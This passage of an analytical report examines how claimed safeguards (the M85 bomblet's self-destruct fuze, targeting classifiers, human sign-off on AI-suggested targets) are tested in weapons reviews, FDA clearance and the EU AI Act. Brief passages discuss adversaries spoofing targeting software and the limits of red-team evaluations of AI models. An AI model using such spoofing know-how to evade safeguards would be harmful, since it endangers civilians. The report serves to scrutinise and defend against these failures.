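# Safety features claimed to justify deployment, and how legal reviews test them

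## How a claimed safeguard becomes permission to deploy

Weapons, medical devices and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can hurt people or treat them unfairly, so the law often requires a decision before anyone uses them. That decision often depends on one feature. The maker may claim, for example, that a bomblet destroys itself if it fails to explode, that a sensor can tell a soldier from a farmer, or that a face matcher works as well on dark skin as on light. Three legal procedures turn such claims into permission to deploy: the review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 treaty on the law of war), the clearance of medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and conformity assessment under the European Union's AI Act.

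Britain's decision on cluster munitions in March 2007 is a clear example. These are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter many small bomblets, and the duds that fail to explode remain a hazard on the ground. On 20 March the Ministry of Defence (2007) announced that it would withdraw its "dumb" cluster munitions at once. But the Defence Secretary, Des Browne, said that the forces would keep using "smart" types with self-destruct mechanisms, according to JURIST's *UK military to stop using 'dumb' cluster bombs* (2007). The type they kept was the M85, an Israeli-made bomblet. Campaigners objected immediately, and the Cluster Munition Coalition's *UK moves closer to cluster bomb ban* (2007) pointed out that M85s had failed in huge numbers in Lebanon the year before.

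Most published references gave the M85 a failure rate below 1 per cent. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study of strike sites in southern Lebanon and Norwegian test firings, put the rate in combat at around 10 per cent. The Foreign Office nevertheless kept to the British position in a letter of 28 May 2008, telling a parliamentary committee that the M85 was not "dumb" because it had a self-destruct mechanism. On the same day the Prime Minister announced the withdrawal of all British cluster munitions, including the M85, and two days later a conference in Dublin adopted a treaty that prohibits it. *Further memorandum from Head, Parliamentary Relations Team, Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (Cooke, 2008) explained both developments to the committee.

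The self-destruct mechanism was a claimed safeguard, meaning a feature or property of a system that its maker or user cites as the reason it may lawfully be deployed. The claim about the M85 concerned reliability. Two other kinds of claim are very common with sensors and software. A classification claim is that a system can tell one class of thing from another, such as combatant from civilian or melanoma from harmless mole. An equal-performance claim is that a system works equally well for different groups of people, or is free of bias. People use the word "discrimination" for both subjects, which causes confusion because a weapon is supposed to discriminate, in the sense of telling targets apart, while a hiring tool is supposed not to, in the sense of treating groups unequally. A system can also classify well but perform unequally. For example, a melanoma detector might sort moles accurately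 on average and still miss far more cancers in dark-skinned patients.

A claim is unsubstantiated if the decision-maker had no adequate test evidence from the conditions of intended use. The claim may still be true, but the decision-maker was wrong to rely on it without that evidence. In *Out of Balance*, Rappert (2005) reviewed fifteen years of British parliamentary statements on cluster munitions and concluded that the government had failed to gather relevant field data, had ignored the field data it did have, and had instead repeated the manufacturers' lower failure rates. Landmine Action, a campaigning organisation, published the study, but the government's own answers support much of it. In July 2003, the Ministry of Defence was asked what reviews it had made of civilian casualties from unexploded bomblets in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan, and it replied that it had made none.

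### Who decides, when, and who gets to know

Under Article 36, the state that wants a weapon must itself judge whether it is lawful. The duty covers new weapons, other new equipment for fighting and new ways of using either. It applies from the time the state first studies them until its forces adopt them. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all situations. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that the treaty does not prescribe the form of the review, so a standing committee, a single defence official or even a commander in the field may conduct it. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews. The United States, which is not a party, conducts them as a matter of policy. States tend to keep the proceedings and results secret, so outsiders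 usually learn that a weapon has entered service but little about the evidence for it.

In the United States, a government agency, the FDA, decides whether a medical device can be marketed, and the company that wants to sell it supplies the evidence. How much evidence the FDA requires depends on the device's risk class and its route to market, which can be 510(k), De Novo or PMA. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the agency's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices has about 1,450 entries. Most came through the 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

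The AI Act gives the first decision to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into service, the provider shows in a conformity assessment that it meets the legal requirements. For some systems, a notified body, an outside organisation designated by an EU state, has to do the checking. The Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but the provider keeps the technical file behind each entry and shows it to the authorities on request. Little of this has been tested in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that other EU safety law already regulates. Providers who follow a harmonised standard, a European technical standard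 cited in the EU's Official Journal, will be presumed to comply. By October 2026 only one such standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared.

### How often a flag is right

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true targets that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-targets that it correctly leaves alone. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true targets. Soldiers and doctors need this last number most, but makers rarely advertise it. It depends on the base rate, which is how common targets are among the people or things the system looks at.

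Suppose a classifier with 95 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity scans 1,000 people, 10 of whom are combatants. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 combatants and 49.5 of the 990 civilians. Only about 16 per cent of the people it flags are combatants, yet its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate. A classifier that never flagged anyone would be 99 per cent accurate on the same group, because 99 per cent of the people are civilians.

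In symbols, with base rate $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $q$ (1 minus the specificity):

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure (2025)* applies the same formula to surveillance systems that look for a few targets among many innocent people. Everything hangs on $\pi$, as the same 95 per cent classifier shows when the crowd changes:

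| Combatants per 1,000 people | People flagged | Combatants among the flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 51 | about 1 | 2% |
| 10 | about 59 | 9 or 10 | 16% |
| 100 | 140 | 95 | 68% |
| 500 | 500 | 475 | 95% |

A developer who tests the system on a balanced set of images, half combatants and half civilians, can truthfully report that 95 per cent of its flags are correct, but an army that uses it in a market town will get results close to those in the top rows of the table. The table also favours the system by assuming that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the town as in the test set. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the two as stable for practical purposes, but allows that study design and the population tested can shift them.

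*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses the likelihood ratio, $s/q$, to measure how good a classifier must be. The ratio is the rate at which a tool flags true cases divided by the rate at which it flags false ones. At a base rate of 1 per cent, it must be at least 99 for half the flags to be right. The classifier in the example has a ratio of 19. With its sensitivity held at 95 per cent, it would need a specificity of just over 99 per cent to get half its flags right, and to get nine in ten right it could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 940. The paper itself is about tools that score US defendants for the risk of violent re-arrest. At a base rate of 3 per cent, such a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for half its flags to be right, and the published evidence suggests that current tools achieve 2 to 6. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it does not change how the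 tool ranks people.

Experts also get this wrong, which matters when a review relies on them to interpret test results. The German public health institute once published an example of a rapid coronavirus test with 80 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, 2 per cent of positive results are correct; if 1,000 in 10,000 are infected, 81.6 per cent are correct. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians and 56 students. On the hardest, another coronavirus scenario, 93 per cent of participants answered incorrectly, and across all eight the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. The sample was small and came from two hospitals and one university, but the result fits decades of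 earlier work, including a study in which 79 per cent of 160 gynaecologists failed a similar problem about breast cancer.

Equal-performance claims are also hard to interpret when base rates differ between groups. "Works equally well for both groups" could mean that flags are right equally often in both, that innocent people in both run the same risk of a false flag, or that the system misses true cases equally often in both. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when two groups have different base rates, no imperfect classifier can achieve all three at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* works through a case with base rates of 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. With one threshold for everyone, flags are right about equally often (73.1 and 68.5 per cent), but the false-positive rate is 26.7 per cent in group A against 9.3 per cent in group B,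 and the system misses 28.2 per cent of true cases in A against 52.6 per cent in B. Lowering the threshold for group B brings both of its error rates to within two percentage points of group A's, but then only about 54 per cent of group B's flags are right. A seller or a critic could honestly call this system equal or unequal depending on the measure, so an equal-performance claim means very little unless the seller specifies which measure was used.

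### How many clean trials it takes

A reliability claim is limited by the number of trials behind it. If a device fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, which is about $3/n$ (the "rule of three"). A hundred trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent, and supporting a claim of "under 1 per cent" takes about 300 such trials.

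The exact figure is 299, and it appears in largely unrelated fields. King and colleagues give it in a statistical annex on bomblets. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches it for safety tests in which evaluators try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical regulators require the rule when a side effect did not appear in a drug's trials, to bound how common it might still be.

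Any failure during the test increases the number of trials needed. With one dud the tester needs 473 trials to support "under 1 per cent", and with three duds 773. Stricter claims also need more trials, and "under 0.1 per cent" takes 2,995 without a single failure. The 95 per cent confidence level means that a device with a true failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass the "under 1 per cent" test less than one time in twenty. The bomblet annex misstates this as a less than 5 per cent probability that the claim is false. That probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

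Rare harms are very hard to measure with a benchmark. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts and two AI models, one that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts and one that does so once in 2,000. The worse model would produce no harmful output on the benchmark about 59 per cent of the time and the better one about 77 per cent, so a perfect score does little to tell them apart.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Bomblets from a single shell are not fully independent, because they share one firing charge and much the same spin. The difference between test conditions and use is usually a bigger problem. In 2006 the Norwegian army fired 9,408 M85s onto flat, hard gravel, a surface on which the main impact fuze works well. The self-destruct device, which was supposed to make the bomblet acceptable, comes into play only when that fuze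 has failed on an armed bomblet. By the count of King and colleagues, the trial therefore tested the device only 35 times, and it failed in nine of them. On soft ground or in thick vegetation, the bomblets would have depended on the device far more often.

The same gap exists with software. An AI system trained on limited or synthetic data can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. Buchan adds that if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes combatants from civilians so well in tests, its record may be "more luck than judgement". More trials of the same kind would not settle whether it was luck, because they would lower the $3/n$ figure only for the test range, not for the battlefield.

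### Five questions

Whatever the product and whichever review it went through, the same five questions bring out how good the case for it was.

1. What exactly did the maker or user claim? Some sources gave the M85 a failure rate of under 1 per cent and others a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, which leaves out every dud that had not armed itself. For a classifier the claim should state the base rate it assumes, and for equal performance, the measure.
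2. Who tested it? Often the maker did, or the armed force that had already bought it.
3. Under what conditions? This covers the ground, the weather, the patients or the job applicants, as well as the number of trials.
4. Who checked the test? Someone other than the tester has to see the raw results and the way the tester arrived at them, including which failures counted as failures.
5. What happened when the claim proved wrong? A decision-maker who gets no reports from the field has no occasion to take permission back. For the M85 the reports came from clearance teams, who were finding the duds in Lebanese olive groves.

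## Autonomous weapons under Article 36 review

Article 36 is a single sentence. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds it, would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The sentence contains nothing about tests, evidence or publication, so states and lawyers have had to work those out for themselves. Autonomous weapons make that job much harder. Such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, so its lawfulness depends heavily on a classification claim, for example that it can tell soldiers from civilians. (Sensor-fuzed shells, which search a small area for armoured vehicles, already do a narrow version of this.)

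*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006) sets out a procedure for Article 36 reviews. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, published the guide after government experts from ten countries commented on the drafts. Buchan follows largely the same steps for AI.

### From definition to verdict

The reviewer first asks whether Article 36 covers the item. A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and it includes its essential parts. The Netherlands and Switzerland give the example of a targeting sensor that a state buys as part of a missile system. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome as one weapon, because detecting an incoming rocket and firing the interceptor form an unbroken chain. A "means" of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A "method"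 is the general way a force uses its weapons, such as sending drones in swarms. A thirty-year-old design counts as "new" for a state that buys it for the first time, and an old weapon can need another review after it is modified or the state joins another treaty.

Reviewers next check whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon. Treaties and customary law ban poison, chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and several other weapons by name. No treaty bans autonomous weapons by name, so an autonomous weapon will normally pass this step unless it fires something already banned.

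One of the remaining general rules prohibits weapons that by their nature cause combatants unnecessary suffering. It concerns wounds, and a machine gun causes the same wounds whether a person or a computer aims it. Another prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A bad classifier might cause a weapon to break this rule, but the threshold for a violation is high. A system that cannot tell a fisherman from a marine may still be usable against warships far from any civilian traffic, in which case it is not indiscriminate by nature and can pass this step of the review.

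Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens clause adds a further test. The clause, which dates from 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Lawand says reviewers should measure a weapon against those principles if no other rule applies. A reviewer who thought it inhumane to let software decide whom to kill could then reject a weapon even if it classified targets perfectly. Buchan thinks that state practice does not support this and that the clause only helps to interpret other rules. The United States told a Geneva meeting in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon.

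The reviewer judges the weapon's normal or expected use and does not have to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost anything. This is sensible, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever describes the expected use. If the army says a weapon is meant for open desert, the reviewer assesses it for that setting.

The reviewer can then approve the weapon, reject it, ask for design changes or approve it with conditions. Lawand argues that a rejection should stop the purchase as a matter of law, because a state can hardly buy what its own reviewers have found illegal. Buchan's example of a conditional approval is an autonomous incendiary weapon that a reviewer should allow only against structures, or vehicles with nobody in or near them. The condition protects people only if the system can tell whether anyone is there, so it adds a second classification claim.

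This procedure leaves a large gap when applied to autonomous weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Damian Copeland, a colonel who directs operations and international law for the Australian Defence Force, points out that traditional reviews do not normally cover the targeting rules. These rules require distinction, proportionality (no attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain) and precautions to spare civilians. Reviewers have left them to commanders, who know the circumstances of each attack. An autonomous weapon's software does part of the commander's work, but a traditional review does not examine how well it does so. Copeland proposes a "functional review" of the software to address this.

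### What the reviewer gets to see

Lawand lists the facts a reviewer needs, beginning with a full technical description and the intended targets. To assess performance, the reviewer looks at the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism (including failure rates), the area the weapon covers, and whether users can limit its effects in time and space. The reviewer also needs data on wounds, likely deaths and environmental damage, and should have the power to order more tests. US Army rules already require a weapon's developer to run experiments and hand over additional information when the Army's chief lawyer asks.

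The guide sets no acceptable failure rate and no minimum number of trials. Two states could therefore review the same weapon using the same data and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the rule.

Australia has gone furthest in writing down what it wants from autonomous systems. Its revised 2024 guide has a part on new technology that builds on the functional review. As Copeland outlines it in the Lieber Institute series, the reviewer takes each of the software's targeting functions in turn, identifies the rule that governs it and the standard it has to meet, and obtains performance data for the places where the army expects to use it. The reviewer then analyses the legal risk, decides how much human control the function needs, and confirms who is responsible for it. Testers run the system through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations, because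 it may perform a function lawfully in one and unlawfully in another. This is an advance on the 2006 list, but it leaves the standard open, so someone still has to decide how many wrongly identified civilians per thousand are too many. In March 2024 the Australian forces planned to try out this review step over the next 12 to 24 months.

A state that buys a weapon has to carry out its own review. Lawand insists that the buyer cannot rely on the vendor's opinion or another state's evaluation, and should get all the relevant data before signing a contract. The vendor has an interest in the outcome, and the other state may have signed different treaties or may plan to use the weapon in different terrain and alongside different equipment. British policy is to review equipment even when an ally already has it in service. But a state's own review does not help much if its figures come from the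 vendor, and Rappert found that British ministers had for years repeated the failure rates that manufacturers gave for cluster munitions.

AI makes it harder for reviewers to be independent of the vendor. Buchan expects reviewers to understand how the developers trained a system and what the test results mean, and accepts that lawyers will need technical experts for this. When a private company has built the system, some of those experts may have to come from the company, in which case colleagues of the people who produced the test results would be explaining them to the reviewer.

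### A vehicle that works in good weather

Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects and attacks targets by pre-programmed criteria to show how test results become conditions on a weapon's use. In tests, the vehicle distinguishes accurately between combatants and civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on unstable ground in bad weather. The reviewer cannot find it lawful in all conditions or ban it outright, so the reviewer approves it and gives commanders a checklist that limits its use to conditions in which it can comply with the principle of distinction.

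Buchan gives no figures, but some invented ones show what the checklist would need to contain. Suppose the vehicle has 95 per cent sensitivity and 99.5 per cent specificity in good conditions, and 80 and 90 per cent in bad ones. The formula for positive predictive value then gives the share of its chosen targets who really are combatants:

| Combatants among the people it sees | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
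|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 66% | 7% |

The bad conditions are clearly ruled out. But even in good weather on a good road, a third of the people the vehicle selects are civilians if only one person in a hundred on the street is a combatant. The example lists speed, ground and weather because those are the conditions the testers varied. The checklist would also need a limit on how many civilians may be nearby, and a reviewer can derive that limit only from the two error rates and an estimate of the mix of civilians and combatants in the crowd.

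The test programme in the example also covers only two of the eight possible combinations of speed, ground and weather, with two settings for each. The results don't show, for example, what happens at low speed on a good road in the rain. To support a claim of "under 1 per cent of civilians wrongly selected" for each combination separately, a tester would need 299 error-free encounters with civilians in each, or 2,392 in total. With less evidence, a cautious reviewer would approve only the one combination that had good results.

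The soldiers who use the weapon then have to know the conditions. Lawand wants them written into the rules of engagement or the weapon's operating procedures. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting, whom Buchan quotes, wanted users and their legal advisers to know exactly which conditions a review had covered, so that they could tell when a planned use fell outside it. A design change would be more reliable, because a soldier in a hurry could not ignore it. For example, engineers could build in a lock that disables the gun above a certain speed. A lock that disables it when too many civilians are present would be much harder to build, because the vehicle would have to recognise civilians, and its ability to do that is in doubt.

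### Four ways the test record can mislead

Buchan gives several reasons to doubt the test results, which the discussion so far has taken at face value. Each reason undermines an assumption behind the statistics of clean trials.

The reviewer does not know what an opaque model is responding to. Suppose that in every test image the combatants carried rifles and the civilians did not. The system might have learned to recognise soldiers, or just long thin objects, in which case it will fire on people carrying rakes. Its test scores would be the same either way. If engineers could explain the model, the reviewer would know which new conditions were dangerous and could ask for tests there, instead of leaving the testers to guess which variations matter.

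Unrepresentative data also weaken the evidence, because a test set drawn from the same incomplete or biased material as the training set will have the same gaps. Biased data can also lead to "discrimination" in the sense of unequal treatment. A system trained on few examples of civilians from a particular ethnic group might mistake them for combatants more often than other civilians, and an overall error rate would not show this. A reviewer would need separate error rates by group, which neither Lawand's list nor the outline of the functional review specifically includes.

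Some systems keep learning after approval. Their test results then cover only an earlier version of the weapon, and no number of trials without failures on that version can establish limits on what the later one will do.

The last problem is that an opponent may hack and reprogram the system, or change the look of something so that the software classifies it as a lawful target. Buchan gives the example of a school bus altered so that the system classifies it as a military transport. The "rule of three" assumes that the cases in use come from the same pool as the test cases, but an opponent chooses cases deliberately and keeps using the ones that work. Three thousand correct decisions about ordinary buses support a failure rate under 0.1 per cent for ordinary buses, but provide no evidence about altered ones. Testers should hire people to attack the system, though this shows only whether those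 people found a way in.

Buchan puts the burden of proof on the technical experts, who must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may restrict it to defensive use, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to operation under direct human control. If those restrictions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that the state cannot deploy the system. Modern neural networks are hard to explain, so many systems would start out under restrictions if reviewers applied this standard.

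### One review or many

If a weapon changes after approval, reviewers must decide when to review it again. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their life. Copeland, writing in the Lieber Institute series, describes three stages. Lawyers first inform the designers of the legal requirements, then determine before use whether the weapon is lawful, and afterwards monitor whether it stays lawful in service. Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders had argued for a similar approach in a 2023 article.

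Buchan disagrees and thinks that Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. For example, a state would need a new review if engineers modified software that passively defends its own networks so that it pursued attackers into theirs, but not if they made an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. This is a persuasive reading of the word "new", and it spares states from constantly reviewing all their weapons. An internal Australian Department of Defence rule, released under a freedom-of-information request, also requires a legal review for "new or materially modified" weapons.

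The drone and the network software are easy cases because an engineer chose to make a change and knew what it was. A system that learns, or that its maker retrains every few weeks on new footage, can change which people it flags without anyone intending to alter its function. Someone has to measure that change to find out whether it is material, and a state that does this is already doing much of the monitoring that Copeland wants.

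Lawand's guide has a third trigger that deals with this better than either position. It calls for a new review when new evidence appears about a weapon's performance or effects, even if the state has already bought the weapon and has not changed it. Belgian and Norwegian rules contain versions of this trigger. The failed M85s that clearance teams found in Lebanon were this sort of evidence. But someone has to collect the evidence, and a state that doesn't examine what its weapons did will have no reason under this trigger to review them again.

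### "A human makes the final decision"

Many military AI systems suggest targets but do not fire weapons, and their defenders stress that a human makes the final decision. This human decision is a claimed safeguard, like a self-destruct fuze, and a reviewer can ask the same questions about it.

The best-known examples are three systems that Israel used in Gaza after October 2023. As Buchan describes them, Lavender combines data to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as possible targets. Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures. Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes, where they are easier to strike than in a tunnel. Human analysts examine the suggestions, more senior intelligence officers choose the targets, and other officers plan when and how to attack.

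The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged Gospel, but the account of Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, which relied on unnamed intelligence officers. They said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct, and that officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

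If the officers' account is right, the human decision added very little. Almost all the names on such a list belong to men, so checking for sex removes hardly any of the errors. If 100 of 1,000 names were wrong, reviewers who caught one error in five and never rejected a correct name would leave 80 wrong names among 980, about 8 per cent. To bring the share under 1 per cent, they would have to catch 91 of the 100. The human reviewer is in effect a second classifier with its own error rate, which testers could measure by mixing known errors into the list and counting how many the officers catch. Until someone does that under realistic time pressure, the claim that "a human makes the final decision" is unsubstantiated.

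It is disputed whether software that helps find targets needs an Article 36 review. Those who think it doesn't argue that it is an intelligence tool that injures nobody, and that the people who use it remain bound by the law of war. US practice fits this view. The Pentagon reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 US Army regulation limits weapon systems to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. Maven, the US military's software for finding targets in surveillance data, would seem to fall outside that definition.

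Buchan argues instead that Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? are means of warfare, even though humans take the final decisions, because they help operators find enemy fighters and structures and so directly affect Israel's offensive capability. On this view, software that maps terrain or navigates a ship is not a means of warfare. Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen drew a similar distinction in 2017, when they wrote that a surveillance system needs review if it gathers and processes information for targeting. The distinction will be hard to apply in practice, because the same map may guide both a supply truck and an air strike. Still, Buchan's position is stronger, because if a human's presence alone exempted a system from review, nobody would test whether the human was any use.

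Buchan also spells out what a review of Where's Daddy? should have contained. The system is designed to find people at home, often in built-up areas, and some of them are of low military value, so its normal use risks excessive civilian deaths. The reviewer should warn commanders of that risk, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike, and make them consider waiting or using a smaller munition. Israel is not a party to the Protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it, although in 2016 it told other states that it regarded legal reviews as the best way to keep to lawful weapons. If Israel reviewed these three systems, it has not published the results.

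### The American rules

The United States, like Israel, is not a party to the Protocol and reviews weapons only as a matter of policy. It has said it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind non-parties. Buchan argues that non-parties still have a narrower duty, because the Geneva Conventions oblige every state to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it, and a state can hardly do that without checking a weapon before its forces use it. That duty would not extend to the early study of a weapon, or to human rights and environmental law.

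The US government describes two stages of legal review in a statement reproduced in CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a reference page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Lawyers first ask whether the law of war would prohibit a new weapon outright, and later review each operation that uses it. The second stage covers the targeting rules that the first leaves out, but it covers them less fully for an autonomous weapon than for a conventional bomb, because the lawyer approves the operation before the software has chosen a target.

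The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued on 25 January 2023, fills some of that gap. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. The British equivalent is "appropriate human oversight". Neither phrase specifies what a tester should measure, and the directive does not require a human to approve each attack.

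The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets concrete rules for testing. Developers must verify the hardware and software, then test the weapon under realistic conditions to show that it works as intended against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or ask the operator for input. Software changes require new tests. Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt category, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in an urgent military need, but not the legal review. Article 36 does not require this much testing or a further review by such senior officials. However, the Pentagon can rewrite its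 directive whenever it likes, while a party to the treaty cannot end its Article 36 duty through an internal policy change.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon had 90 days to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, objected that the existing definitions needed only an update. Tan worries that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition also matters for the evidence, because it determines which weapons go to senior officials for review. A narrower definition would let more systems into service without that review, even if the testing rules stayed the same.

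The 90 days ended in September, and it remains unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. Meanwhile, it has gone ahead with other plans. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials were setting deadlines for the new command, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed it.

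### Who reviews, and who finds out

The figure of fewer than 20 reviewing countries dates from 2019, when it appeared in The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, Buchan's source. It counts only the states that outsiders know about. In 2006 six countries had given the ICRC the documents that set up their procedures: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Britain and France said they conducted reviews under internal instructions, but did not share those instructions. Sweden and the United States had started in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. More states may conduct reviews by now, but most parties to the treaty have probably never carried out the reviews that Article 36 requires.

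States differ in how much they disclose about their reviews. A state must tell other parties about its procedure if they ask, but it need not publish a review's findings. Lawand cites a 2001 presentation by W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, who said that most American review reports were unclassified and open to freedom-of-information requests. Swedish, Belgian and Australian reviews were also subject to public-access laws, with exceptions for national security. Those exceptions are likely to apply widely to AI-enabled weapons. Copeland wrote in the Lieber Institute series that until shortly before March 2024 no state had disclosed even its general approach to reviewing autonomous weapons.

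Governments have become somewhat more open about method since then. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports on the third in a series of expert meetings that Australia began in 2023. At that meeting, held in Geneva in March 2025, officials presented their national practices to each other. Australia's new military AI policy also commits the country to Article 36 reviews, though The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) says it reads more like a statement of intent.

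Neither Lawand's guide, which covers only published procedures, nor Buchan's article, whose conditional approvals are hypothetical, names an autonomous weapon that a review has rejected or restricted. Reviewers may well have done both in secret, perhaps often. But outsiders cannot distinguish a strict reviewer whose refusals are secret from a lenient one who has never refused anything. Secrecy also keeps reviewers in different countries from comparing standards.

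### Geneva, and whether reviews are enough

The alternative to leaving all this to national reviewers is a treaty. States have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Its review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty negotiated within a year.

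*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, describes an all-night session that broke up over Russian objections just before five in the morning on 21 November. The conference then asked states only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. An expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and is to recommend whether the text should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

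The Guardian noted that the CCW had not produced a new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The CCW's last restriction, on mines and booby-traps, dates from 1996. A 2003 protocol deals with clearing explosives after a war and does not restrict any weapon.

This record is one of the better arguments for relying on reviews. Reviews rest on law that already binds most states, and no single country can block them. They also suit a technology that changes quickly, because the reviewer assesses a particular weapon for a particular use and does not need a definition of autonomy that 128 governments can accept. A review that begins at the study stage can change a design before changes become expensive. There is also little else to rely on, since the EU's AI Act excludes military systems.

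The opposing arguments are mostly about who conducts the reviews, which is usually the ministry that wants the weapon. Most states appear not to conduct reviews at all, those that do have no common standard of evidence, and outsiders rarely see the outcome. States could fix much of this without a treaty by publishing their test standards and more of their results. France has suggested that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together, which would be a start.

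Even if every state reviewed weapons honestly and in public, reviewers could apply only existing rules. Suppose an autonomous weapon distinguishes well between civilians and combatants, stays within its conditions of use and causes no unnecessary suffering. A reviewer who shares Buchan's view of the Martens clause would then have no ground to reject it, even if most governments objected to letting a machine choose whom to kill. Only states can create a rule against this, by treaty or through custom.

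But a treaty would not solve the evidence problem. Even if states agreed that humans must keep control over each attack, someone in each country would still have to determine whether an officer with a list of names and 20 seconds to decide was exercising that control.

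## The M85 bomblet and the 1 per cent failure claim

Outsiders can rarely check whether a weapon's claimed safeguard works, because armies keep their test data private and few people count the failures afterwards. The M85 is an exception because clearance teams could count and examine the duds left in southern Lebanon in 2006, and Norway was unusually open about its own test results.

### Two fuzes, one detonator

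The M85 is a metal cylinder 42 mm wide that weighs about 300 grams. A copper cone inside it forms a jet that can pierce 10 cm of armour, and the casing bursts into about 1,200 fragments that are likely to kill anyone within 10 metres. The 155 mm shells that carried M85s into Lebanon each held 49, stacked with the fuze of one bomblet in the hollow base of the next. The bomblets can land up to 100 metres from the centre of the strike, which makes the weapon useful against scattered vehicles but also endangers anyone else in the area.

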